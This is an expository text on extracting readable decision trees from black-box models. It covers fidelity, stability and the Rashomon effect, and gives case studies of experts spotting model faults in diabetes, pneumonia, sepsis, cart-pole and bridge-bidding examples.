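A tree's fidelity can depend heavily on the records used to test it. Suppose 30% of the records in a test set contain combinations of values that no real patient has. One tree matches the model on 90% of the realistic records and all of the impossible ones, for an overall fidelity of 93%. Another matches it on 99% of the realistic records and 60% of the impossible ones, for 87%. The second tree is more useful to a physician who wants to know how the model behaves on real patients, although its overall fidelity is lower.

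In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) draw each feature evenly across its observed range, partly because this simplifies their proofs. This can easily produce more impossible records than realistic ones. For example, suppose two measurements on a scale from 0 to 1 never differ by more than 0.1 in a real patient. Drawing each evenly and independently gives a realistic pair only 19% of the time. With a third measurement that must also stay within 0.1 of the other two, only 2.8% of the combinations are realistic.

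Lu and Lee ran into this problem when they extracted trees from models of Boston house prices. Two branches of one tree contained no real houses, and Lu and Lee recommended ignoring those branches. According to a branch in another tree, a large house in a poorer area could cost less than a smaller one in a richer area, but that branch covered only 1.2% of the 506 houses, or about six. They advise checking the percentage of real records at each node, which takes almost no effort and would help any reader of an extracted tree.

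Even realistic inputs can differ from the ones used for extraction. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in the middle 80% of the income range and tested a linear surrogate on the two ends. In the lowest tenth, fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. Some of this drop may be due to the measure, because R² compares the disagreements with the spread of the network's predictions, and the same disagreements lower the score more when the spread is narrow. In the highest tenth, the network became less accurate, but fidelity stayed at about 0.65 and so did not reveal this. The network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93, while the surrogate's rose from 0.72 to 0.84, so the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network.

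The choice of inputs doesn't matter if the tree must match the model everywhere, as the 2020 born-again method requires for forests. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A tree that matches everywhere may also be too large to read.

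### Repeating the extraction

Bastani and colleagues tested stability by extracting ten trees from the same diabetes forest. For each pair of trees, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold, then averaged the shares over all pairs.

| Samples | Their algorithm | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Sampling inside each branch helps a lot, but about a third of the nodes still differed at 20,000 samples. The measure is strict, since a threshold of 35.1 instead of 35 counts as a different node, and a change near the top can stop every node below it from matching. Even so, Bastani and colleagues used only 1,000 samples per node for their main diabetes results, half the smaller sample size in the table, so a reader of one of those trees would have had good reason to ask for a second extraction.

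In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) check at each node whether a question is likely to be chosen again before they add it to the tree.

1. Draw a batch of artificial records that reach the node, by making small random changes to real ones, and label them with the model.
2. Find the question with the largest gain. For each rival question, estimate the probability that a fresh batch would put the rival ahead.
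3. Add up these probabilities. The total is an upper limit on the chance that a repeat would choose a different question.
4. If the total is below a chosen level, such as 10%, accept the question. Otherwise draw more records and return to step 2.
5. If the batch reaches a preset maximum, accept the leading question anyway.

The second step relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the gap between two gains follows a bell curve when the batch is large. Let Δ be the observed gap, *n* the number of records and *σ* the standard deviation of a single record's contribution to the gap. Then

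probability that the rival wins next time ≈ Φ( −Δ√*n* / (*σ*√2) )

The √2 appears because both the present batch and the next one vary by chance. Suppose Δ is 0.01, *σ* is 0.4 and *n* is 1,000. The rival then has a 29% chance of winning next time, and lowering that to 10% would take about 5,300 records. If Δ were 0.001, it would take about 530,000, because a gap one tenth as large needs 100 times as many records.

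Zhou and colleagues simulated data with five features and an almost tree-shaped pattern, trained one forest on 1,000 records, and extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times. With a maximum of 10,000 or 100,000 records per node, the repeats produced several different trees. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the maximum was a million. Yet the trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the maximum hardly changed this. A hospital that checked only this agreement would not know that another run could produce a tree with different questions.

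Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on 836 people's answers to an 88-question survey for severe depression. With up to 500,000 artificial records per question, the same tree appeared in 86 of 100 repeats. It diagnoses a person with at most five questions, and they report 90% consistency. The result is encouraging, although the method allows a 10% risk per question. If 15 questions each carried the full risk independently, the whole tree would come out the same only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of the time. The test is conservative, so the actual risk is usually lower.

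Zhou and colleagues also use a test to decide when to stop growing the tree. For random forests, they can estimate how much the predictions would vary with different training data, and so whether differences within a leaf are more than noise. In a simulation with one true split, the test correctly allowed that split in 497 of 500 data sets and never allowed a second. In the depression data and in a set of criminal records, real differences remained within leaves even after five levels of questions. A small tree can therefore be stable and still leave out much of what the forest has learned.

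Lu and Lee proved a result about the threshold in a question, such as the age in "is the patient 50 or older?" Their proof assumes that there is a single best threshold, that the inputs are uniformly random, and that the algorithm chooses each split greedily. As the number of samples *n* grows, the estimated threshold then approaches the best one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For a feature that ranges from *a* to *b*, an approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

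3(*b* − *a*) / (2(*n* − 1))

For ages from 20 to 80 and 1,001 samples, that is only 0.09 years either way. This seems too optimistic for most real models, because the proof first averages out all the other features so that the model's answer depends on age alone. In actual samples the other features also vary, which makes the best age harder to locate. The proof also treats one feature at a time, so it gives no sample size for choosing between age and cholesterol, the kind of choice for which Zhou and colleagues needed up to a million records.

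Lu and Lee's algorithm deals with that choice by finding the best split at a node about 100 times with fresh samples, recording the feature selected each time, and adopting the most common result. To save time, it does this only for the upper nodes, which people will read, and grows large ordinary subtrees below them to keep the predictions accurate.

They tested it on an invented function of two variables, using a forest trained on 50 points. Of the nine readable splits, eight used the same variable in every repeat and the ninth did so 97% of the time. Over 100 simulations, the extracted trees had a median squared error of 12.14 against the true function, compared with 20.32 for trees fitted directly to the 50 points. Choosing between two variables is much easier than choosing among the 384 features in the diabetes data, so these figures probably overstate the method's stability. The lower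 error is more interesting because it confirms, where the true function is known, that a tree extracted from a forest can capture something a directly grown tree misses.

The model stayed fixed in all these tests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether a different sample of training data would produce a different model and hence a different tree.

### Equally good models, different trees

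The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different models can predict about equally well, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Researchers now often speak of a Rashomon set, which *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines as all the models whose loss, a measure of error, is within a chosen percentage of the best model's.

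Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, constructed a small example. They generated 1,000 records with three closely correlated features, and computed the outcome from the first two plus random noise. The third had no effect. Four models, trained on the same data, all scored an R² of 0.729 on test data:

| Model | How it uses the features |
|---|---|
| Linear model | Mostly the first, with a third of the weight or less on the second and a small negative weight on the third |
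| Decision tree | Only the first |
| Random forest | All three, with the first about twice as strong as each of the others |
| Neural network | The first and second equally, and the third in a pattern that rises and falls |

An expert who saw only the tree would conclude that the second feature doesn't matter, and one who saw only the forest would think that the third feature does. Each would be right about the model they saw but wrong about the world. Biecek and colleagues designed the data and tuned the models to produce this result, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

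Equally accurate models can also differ on individual patients. Two models with error rates of 10% can disagree on up to 20% of patients, by the same argument that gives the error bound. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that changing only a network's random starting values or the order of its training data typically produces a different network with nearly the same performance. It measures how much a set of such models differs by "ambiguity", the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree.

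The Boston house prices are a real example of different models leading to different trees. Lu and Lee extracted one tree from a random forest and another from a support vector machine. Both trees gave high importance to the social status of the neighbourhood and the number of rooms, but the forest's tree also featured air pollution, while the other featured crime. Lu and Lee call both interpretations valid and suggest that an estate agent use the pollution tree for clients who care about nature and the crime tree for clients who care about safety. This is bad advice if the client wants to know what drives prices, because the client's interests don't affect which account is true. They also suggest looking for splits that appear in trees from several models, which is much better advice.

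Many trees can fit the same set of labels almost equally well. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that finds every small tree whose score is close to the best. In one analysis, these trees formed clusters with different questions at the root, but on a set of congressional voting records only one tree qualified. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) aims to compute such sets more efficiently. These programs normally use real outcomes as labels, but a hospital could give them the model's answers instead and check whether the blood-pressure question appears in most of the good trees or only a few.

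*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes policy networks that learned from the same expert examples and behave identically when they control the system, but differ internally. A tree fitted to their actions in the states they visit can't distinguish them. The paper also reports that combining such policies can perform better than any single one when conditions change, so their differences may matter in states missing from the tree's training data.

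The Rashomon effect matters a great deal when the goal is discovery, because a rule that appears in only one of ten equally accurate models is weak evidence about diabetes itself. It doesn't matter to someone validating the model a hospital actually uses, who needs an accurate account of that model even if another would have worked as well.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should not rely on such explanations at all. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, she argues, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

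She adds that an explanation could agree with the model almost perfectly and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a score that depends only on age and criminal history.

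She proposes instead building a model from the start that people can read. She reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences predicts arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Readable models were more useful because engineers could spot mistakes in the data, and correcting these mistakes improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

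The claim about 90% agreement is too strong for a model that anyone can query. A physician can run the tree and the model on the same patient and see whether they agree, so the 10% of cases where the tree is wrong can be detected. The point about features is harder to answer, because agreement on a patient doesn't show that the tree and the model used the same features. Someone with access to the model can change only a defendant's recorded race and see whether the score changes. ProPublica's published data don't allow this test, because the scores in them are for actual defendants.

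### What if the model is already in use?

The person who wants an explanation often did not choose the model. A regulator has to examine the product a company sells, and advice about what the company should have built comes too late. Rudin herself accepts that explanations can expose faults. She describes a neural network for X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, and says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

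This reply works better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a branch looks suspicious, the regulator can run the model on cases of that kind and judge it by its answers, so the tree's inaccuracy does little harm. But the model may still have a fault in a group the tree never mentions, such as the kidney patients, even if no branch looks suspicious.

Already being in use is not a good reason to keep a model. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. An extracted tree could help with either rule, because a tree nearly as accurate as the model is a candidate to replace it.

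### What if the tree is only for learning?

An expert may want to learn from the tree without letting it make decisions. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) favours this use and gives the example of researchers who studied the chess program AlphaZero to test ideas about the game. An idea drawn from a tree can be valuable even if the tree is often wrong, provided someone tests the idea before acting on it.

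Rudin accepts that opaque models can help with knowledge discovery, for example by showing what accuracy is achievable. But she argues that if a pattern is strong enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a well-made interpretable model might find it too. Extracted trees beat directly grown ones in Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test and in Lu and Lee's simulation, but this doesn't settle the question, because the direct trees in both cases came from greedy algorithms. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that programs can now search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. A fair test would compare an extracted tree with a tree found this way.

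### What if the model really is more accurate?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, meaning that it is not inevitable. Her 2025 essay distinguishes noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes (two patients with identical records may differ in whether they develop diabetes), from problems where the inputs determine the answer (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair). She accepts that very complicated networks dominate image and language tasks.

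She expects simple models to perform about as well as complicated ones on noisy problems because of the Rashomon effect. Noise makes complicated models generalise badly, which leads people to use simpler kinds of model and leaves many models with about the same accuracy. When there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. She cites Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

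Some noisy problems fit this pattern less well. On the Boston house prices, Lu and Lee's forest had a squared error of 10.9, compared with 24.9 for an ordinary tree and 23.2 for a linear model. Their extracted tree scored 14.9, but it used large subtrees that are not meant for people to read. They didn't try the optimised trees or the more flexible additive models that Rudin recommends, so the true gap between the forest and a readable model may be smaller. The gap is clearer on some control tasks. On one of Ringer and Tokic's walking and running tasks, even a very large tree earned less than half the network's reward.

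Where the accuracy gap between the model and small trees is real, it also limits what a tree can show about the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of cases and every tree small enough to read is wrong on at least 15%. By the error bound, a tree's error rate is at most the model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, so every readable tree must disagree with the model on at least 10% of cases. The larger the model's advantage over small trees, the less accurately any small tree can describe it. An expert who extracts a tree because no simple model is good enough should therefore expect the tree to miss part of what makes the model good.

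One compromise is to use the tree in place of the model for only some cases. The 2026 survey on combinatorial optimisation describes hybrid systems that send some cases to an interpretable component and the rest to an opaque one. A hospital could use its tree for patients in leaves with high measured fidelity and the full model for the others. The physician would then know which patients' predictions the tree does not explain.

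## Case reports of experts checking a model through its rules

The branch about blood-pressure tablets in the first example is invented, but the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes forest had a very similar branch, which gave some patients a low risk because they had nail fungus.

### Nail fungus and diabetes

The case began with the electronic records of 578 patients at one healthcare provider, 11.8% of whom had type 2 diabetes. The provider could use a good prediction to decide which patients to help with diet and other habits before the disease develops. The two accounts of the case differ in some details. The 2017 paper reports 384 features and mentions one physician. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer, undated account by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, reports 382 features and three physicians. The 382 features are age, gender,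 the 200 most frequent diagnoses, the 150 most frequent medications and the 30 most frequent laboratory tests.

According to the longer account, the physicians heard about the model's purpose, data and features before they saw the tree, and they thought the approach was reasonable. The problem was visible only in the tree, in a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. The tree labels these patients high risk by default, but low risk if their record also mentions nail fungus, abdominal pain, red blood cells in the urine or arthritis medication.

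None of these is known to protect against diabetes. Nail fungus is more common in people with diabetes. The physicians expected extra diagnoses to mean poorer health and therefore a higher risk.

They then thought of an explanation. A patient with nail fungus on record must have seen a doctor, who would probably have noticed the patient's age and cholesterol and recommended ways to avoid diabetes. A patient with no such entries may not have seen a doctor or had any advice for a long time. If so, the forest is dangerous to use for its intended purpose, because it would lead the provider to stop helping patients whose risk was low only because they had been getting help.

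Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the records, so the extraction had not created it. A tree for a second provider had a similar branch, in which chest pain, muscle pain and antidepressants lowered the predicted risk of non-smokers over 48 with high blood pressure.

Finally, they counted visits. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in those with no visits in the past year than in those with one. It became more common again beyond one visit, as one would expect if sicker people see doctors more often. In the longer account, Bastani and colleagues used the records of 9,370 patients from 375 other providers for this count. They left out the original provider because its records had suggested the idea, so a coincidence in them would have shown up again.

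The visit counts fit the physicians' explanation but do not prove it. The outcome was a diabetes diagnosis at the most recent visit, and people who have stayed away for a year may come back because they have symptoms. That would also make diabetes more common among patients with no earlier visits, even if doctors' advice prevented no cases. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know who received advice, which the model's data did not include. Under either explanation, nail fungus is a sign of contact with a doctor and a bad reason to withhold help.

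The tree's use of nail fungus in particular probably doesn't matter much. Repeated extractions from this forest produced noticeably different trees, so a second one might well have tested for some other minor complaint. The physicians' explanation would still apply, because it covers any diagnosis that requires a visit.

### Why importance scores missed the pattern

A common way to summarise a forest is to score each feature by how much it contributes to the predictions overall. None of the features in the odd branch scored in the top 40.

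Abdominal pain shows why. Its correlation with diabetes was 0.0081 across all patients, practically zero, and −0.098 among patients over 50 with high cholesterol. Even a correlation this small can reflect a large difference when one of two yes-or-no features is rare. Suppose 30% of the group had diabetes and 10% had abdominal pain. A correlation of −0.098 would then mean that about 16.5% of the patients with abdominal pain had diabetes, compared with 31.5% of the others.

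An overall score averages this group with everyone else, so the effect almost vanishes. Even a high score would not have helped much, because these scores measure how much the forest uses a feature, not whether the feature raises or lowers the risk. The tree showed the pattern because it split on age and cholesterol first.

### What the second provider's tree revealed

Comparing the two providers' trees also exposed differences in how doctors recorded the same conditions. American providers at the time used a coding system called ICD-9, which has several codes for high cholesterol and related conditions. The tree for the original provider asked about code 272.4, while the tree for the second provider asked about 272.2. It also asked about impaired fasting glucose, a form of pre-diabetes that never appeared in the original provider's trees. The share of patients with each diagnosis explains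 why:

| Diagnosis | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified hyperlipidemia (272.4) | 30% | 18% |
| Mixed hyperlipidemia (272.2) | 2% | 19% |
| Impaired fasting glucose | 1% | 10% |

Pre-diabetes was probably not actually ten times as common at the second provider. That provider may have screened more patients, or its doctors may have been more careful to record the result. A forest trained at the original provider could therefore do badly at the second, where it would miss high cholesterol in many patients with code 272.2. An expert can learn this from the trees without knowing which code is medically more appropriate.

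The physicians noticed another oddity in the second provider's tree. Among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, it gave the younger ones a higher risk. They suggested that high cholesterol is more alarming in a young person because it is unusual, or that doctors work harder to prevent diabetes in older patients. Both ideas are plausible. If the first is correct, the model is right to give younger patients a higher risk, but if the second is correct, the model has the same problem as with nail fungus. Nobody tested either idea, so this branch can't be treated as a discovery about diabetes.

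### How much weight the diabetes case can bear

The 2017 paper reports an F1 of 0.24, which suggests a poor model, while the longer account reports an AUROC of 0.84. AUROC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with diabetes than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Both figures can be right because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, whereas F1 also depends on the cutoff between low and high risk.

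A readable list of rules scored 0.80 on the same measure, and a small linear model scored 0.79. With only about 21 cases of diabetes in the test set, a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance, so Rudin would presumably question whether the provider needed the forest.

Records from hundreds of other providers support the link with visits, so it doesn't depend on one person's opinion. But one physician's success in noticing the branch, or that of three who talked it over, is weak evidence that another physician would have noticed it. The tree in the longer account also splits on shoulder disorders and impotence medication, which the published discussion doesn't address. These splits may be harmless, or they may be further signs of contact with a doctor.

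(The same work tested 46 graduate students on reading the tree, but that experiment measured comprehension and did not ask them to judge the model.)

### A policy that broke two symmetries

The pole-balancing policy of Bastani and colleagues could be checked against something firmer than medical opinion. The policy chooses whether to push the cart left or right from four numbers: the cart's position *x* and velocity *v*, and the pole's angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*. Gravity is the same everywhere on the track and has no preference for left or right. A policy π that respects this should satisfy two conditions:

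- π(*x* + *c*, *v*, *θ*, *ω*) = π(*x*, *v*, *θ*, *ω*) for any distance *c*, so moving the whole system along the track does not change the push
- π(−*x*, −*v*, −*θ*, −*ω*) = the opposite of π(*x*, *v*, *θ*, *ω*), so a mirror image of the situation reverses the push.

The extracted 15-node tree broke both. Bastani and colleagues traced the faults to the simulator. Every run started from a similar position, so position and velocity were closely correlated, and the policy could use one in place of the other. The pole also usually began by falling to the left, so the policy mainly countered falls in that direction. It might therefore fail if a run began somewhere else or if the pole fell to the right. The policy's high average reward did not reveal this, because the test runs began the same way as the training runs.

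The tree's asymmetries probably came from the policy. The extraction algorithm can also introduce asymmetries, since it chooses one threshold at a time from a limited sample. But a second surrogate, a set of if-then rules, showed the same ones, and the tree's outputs matched the policy's when both were checked for symmetry.

The first condition holds only on an endless track. In the usual version of the task, a run ends when the cart reaches the edge, so a good policy should depend somewhat on the cart's position. The mirror condition still holds there, as long as the track is the same length on both sides.

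Once someone suspects a broken symmetry, a computer can confirm it without the tree by drawing 1,000 states, reflecting each one, and counting how often the policy fails to reverse its push. Medicine has few rules as exact as this symmetry. No equation gives the effect of nail fungus on a patient's risk of diabetes, so that case needed a physician and then thousands of records.

### Asthma and pneumonia

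The best-known case of experts catching a dangerous pattern is older and did not involve extraction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the 1990s that compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

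Doctors regard asthma as a serious complication in pneumonia patients, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule as a reason to send them home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk of death.

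The program learned this rule from patients' outcomes, not from the neural network's answers, so the rule was direct evidence about the records but only indirect evidence about the network. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern and worried that it might have learned others that no rule had revealed. They decided not to use the network on patients and preferred logistic regression, which was less accurate but easier to inspect.

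An extracted tree might have let the researchers examine the network itself. Once they knew to check asthma, they could also have run a simpler test by giving the network the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two predictions. The rules were valuable mainly because they showed which of the many features to test.

### Treatment policies for intensive care

A treatment policy recommends treatment, so a mistake like the one about asthma could harm patients more directly. The usual test case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy learns from hospital records what doses to give of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the central difficulty, which is that the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons the records do not fully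 capture. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes that, according to critics, some learned policies recommend incorrect and even dangerous treatment, especially for more severely ill patients.

Statistical tests often can't settle whether such a policy is safe. Nobody can ethically try it on patients first, so researchers estimate its results from past patients whose recorded treatment resembled what the policy would have done, and there may be very few of them. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) used sepsis records to score policies from −100 if every patient dies to 100 if every patient survives. Actual care scored 71.6. Choosing treatments at random scored 97.9, the best estimate of any policy tested, but that estimate carried about as much information as 1.6 ordinary patients, compared with 2,297 for actual care.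 The estimates for four policies from standard learning methods were based on the equivalent of between 1.7 and 19.3 patients.

A clinician's reading of the policy therefore matters more. *From Black Box to Bedside* describes sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III, a large public database of intensive-care records, and then turned into shallow trees that clinicians could read. A second abstract of the work, *Black Box to Bedside*, reports that the trees have near-perfect fidelity. But there appears to be no published account of clinicians going through such a tree and rejecting particular branches. The abstracts report that "clinician agreement" rose from 0.231 to 0.906, but this appears to mean agreement with the treatments in the records, not approval by clinicians who looked at the rules. A policy that nearly always copies recorded treatment would probably look sensible to a physician, whether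 or not that treatment was best.

Other work comes close. *POETREE* (2022) asked five practising physicians about different ways to display a policy, and they favoured trees, but preferring a format does not amount to checking the medical content. Matsson and colleagues fitted trees to clinicians' own choices and compared the tree for rheumatoid arthritis with guidelines and earlier findings. It agreed with them, for example on which drugs patients usually receive first. Since there was no target model, the comparison validated a description of current practice.

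The case closest to a full review uses 19 groups of patients instead of a tree. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied dangerously low blood pressure in 15,653 intensive-care stays. They looked for groups of similar patients who had received different treatments, and trained three policies, each with a different goal, to choose among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. They compared the policies' choices with those clinicians had made.

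Some recommendations made medical sense. In one group, blood pressure was only slightly low and most other measurements were reassuring. Clinicians tended to give this group vasopressors, but two of the three policies recommended no treatment, which Zhang and colleagues thought might well be reasonable.

Other recommendations raised doubts. One group of patients had already received a lot of fluid and vasopressors and needed high levels of oxygen. The policies tended to recommend still more fluid and vasopressors, although clinicians might hold back for fear of fluid building up in the lungs. In the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the policies recommended no treatment at all. These patients usually did badly whatever doctors tried, so the policies had learned that treatment made little difference. Zhang and colleagues marked these recommendations for further investigation,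 without claiming that either the policies or the clinicians were right.

Feedback from clinicians also changed the method, adding features and focusing it on patients whose average arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. The estimated advantage of one policy over current practice grew from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final version. This estimate has its own limits, but it drew on far more patients than the estimates for the sepsis policies did, because the method recommended only treatments that clinicians had often chosen.

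Experts can also find faults without a tree or a panel of clinicians. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a neural-network policy that achieved the best possible survival rate in a simulation built from about 17,000 patient records. Gross removed one input at a time and measured how much the policy's choices changed. The policy depended mostly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on the patient's changing condition. Gross considers this a weakness that ordinary testing would miss.

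A tree of that policy would probably split on earlier doses near the top, and a reader would need medical knowledge to see the problem. In the tree that Matsson and colleagues fitted to the rheumatoid arthritis data, the patient's previous treatment also dominated a large part of the tree. That is sensible for a long-term disease, because patients should usually stay on a drug that works. In sepsis, a patient's condition can change within hours, so continuing the last dose could be a serious mistake.

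### The faults that experts miss

The diabetes, cart-pole and pneumonia cases show that people can catch serious errors by reading a model's rules, but we can't estimate from them how often people miss such errors. Researchers who introduce a method have good reason to publish an example in which it worked. If a physician approves a tree and overlooks a fault, there may be nothing to publish, because nobody knows about the fault.

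In all these cases, the errors were easier to spot because the rules contradicted what people already believed. Nail fungus and asthma should not lower anyone's risk, and a balancing policy should not favour one side. If the diabetes forest had instead exaggerated the danger of smoking, a physician would probably have accepted the branch because it pointed in the expected direction.

For their longer account, Bastani and colleagues interviewed 17 people from healthcare, finance and other fields, two of whom described faults that went unnoticed until a model was in use. A data scientist at a food-delivery company had built a model that predicted delays very accurately in tests but failed in a live trial, because one of its features contained information that the company recorded only after the delivery. A physician described a similar problem with a hospital warning system. Both believed that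 a readable summary would have exposed the problem earlier because the feature would have looked suspiciously powerful. They may be right, but they already knew the cause when they made this judgment.

Some interviewees did not think they could check a model this way. Staff at non-profit organisations used predictions to find regions with many girls out of school, for example, but had little experience making such predictions themselves. They did not feel able to tell a sensible rule from a mistaken one.

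To measure how often experts miss faults, researchers could plant known faults in a set of models, extract a tree from each, and count how many of the faults the experts find. They would need to plant a fairly large number, because even if the experts found all of 20 planted faults, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

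## Case reports and observation of experts finding strategies they did not know

The physicians who read the diabetes tree were checking a model for faults. An expert can learn a new strategy from a tree only if the model has learned something the expert doesn't know and the tree preserves it. Games are a good place to look for such cases because the rules are exact and a computer can generate as many deals or positions as researchers need.

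### A bridge decision without an agreed rule

Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model*, chose a decision in the card game bridge for which experts had not agreed on a precise rule. Four people play in two partnerships, North and South against East and West, with 13 cards each. They begin with an auction, in which a bid is a promise to win a certain number of the 13 rounds, or tricks, usually with one suit as trumps. The highest card of the suit led wins a trick unless someone plays a trump.

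West opens the auction with four spades, which is a promise to win ten tricks with spades as trumps. The bid usually shows at least seven spades but not many high cards. North doubles, which raises the stakes and usually shows a strong hand with at least three cards in each of the other suits. East passes, and South has two choices:

- pass, and try to stop West from winning ten tricks
- bid, and try to win at least 11 tricks, usually with another suit as trumps.

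Players measure a hand's strength in points: four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack.

Ventos and colleagues used simulation to work out the better choice for many different South hands.

1. Bridge experts wrote 17 rules describing the hands on which West would open four spades, and three for the hands on which North would double. They adjusted the rules after looking at sample deals.
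2. A computer dealt 1,000 South hands that could occur in this auction. For each one, it kept South's cards and redealt the other 39 until it had 1,000 deals that fitted the rules.
3. A program called a double-dummy solver calculated how many tricks each side would win in each possible contract if all four players could see every card.
4. A hand got the label "bid" if some contract scored better on average than defending against four spades, and "pass" if defending was clearly better. Ventos and colleagues dropped 39 hands that were too close to call.

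This left 961 hands, 623 labeled "pass" and 338 labeled "bid". A player who always passed would match 65% of the labels.

The simulation takes the place of the target model here. Nobody trained it, but like a trained model it gives an answer for any hand without giving a reason that a player can read. Ventos and colleagues report how often their trees and rules match the simulation's labels, which is a measure of fidelity to the simulation, though they call it accuracy.

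### Turning a tree into five rules

They grew their trees with Tilde, a program that can test relations between cards. For example, a single test can check whether a hand has any suit with at least six cards, while an ordinary tree would need a separate test for each suit. At first the tests also covered very specific features, such as the exact high cards in a suit, and the trees averaged 49 nodes and matched 83.7% of the labels on held-out hands. Without the most specific tests, the trees averaged 22 nodes and matched 89.8%. A random forest that used only the plain card data matched 86.8%, and each of its 100 trees had about 242 nodes.

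The experts then studied a tree with only 15 nodes but still found it hard to interpret. They said that trees were generally harder to read than the lists of rules that another program produced. For example, a hand with a single spade and a five-card suit reaches the answer "bid" only after seven questions, one of which is whether the hand has exactly six points.

With the experts' help, Ventos and colleagues rewrote the tree as five rules for when to bid. Two of them are:

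- Bid with six or more cards in a suit other than spades, or with at least 16 points.
- Bid with exactly one spade, 6 to 15 points, and a 5-4-3-1 or 5-5-2-1 shape (the numbers of cards in the four suits, longest first).

The second rule comes from the seven-question path. They removed the question about exactly six points because it was based on only three hands. They also replaced "a five-card suit" with the two shapes, to put the condition in terms that players use. This replacement doesn't change which hands the rule covers, because a hand with one spade whose longest suit has five cards must have one of those shapes. The other rules cover hands with no spades and certain hands with two.

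The five rules matched 90.6% of the labels on all 961 hands, slightly better than the average tree did on its test hands. However, the counts at the leaves of the 15-node tree add up to 310, so about a third of the 961 hands were used to grow it. If every error fell among the other 651 hands, the rules would still match about 86% of them. One apparent error is the paper's example of a hand with three spades, five hearts and eight points. None of the five rules applies to it, so South should pass under the rules, but the hand is labeled "bid".

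### What the second model added

Ventos and colleagues next limited the learning programs to the terms in the five rules. They brought back questions about the shape of the hand, added one about the number of spades, and removed several others. The results on the test hands were:

| Method | Labels matched | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, first vocabulary | 83.7% | 49 nodes |
| Tree, without the most specific questions | 89.8% | 22 nodes |
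| Tree, experts' vocabulary | 87.3% | 16 nodes |
| Rules, experts' vocabulary | 88.2% | 20 rules |

One set of learned rules matched 89.7% of the labels on all 961 hands, about nine fewer hands than the experts' version. The experts condensed the learned set into six rules very similar to their own five. One difference is that the condensed rules call for a bid with any hand of at least 14 points, instead of 16.

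Ventos and colleagues take the similarity between the two sets of rules as a sign that the process has settled. It would be stronger confirmation if the sets were independent, but the second program learned from the same pool of hands and the same simulation, using terms borrowed from the first set.

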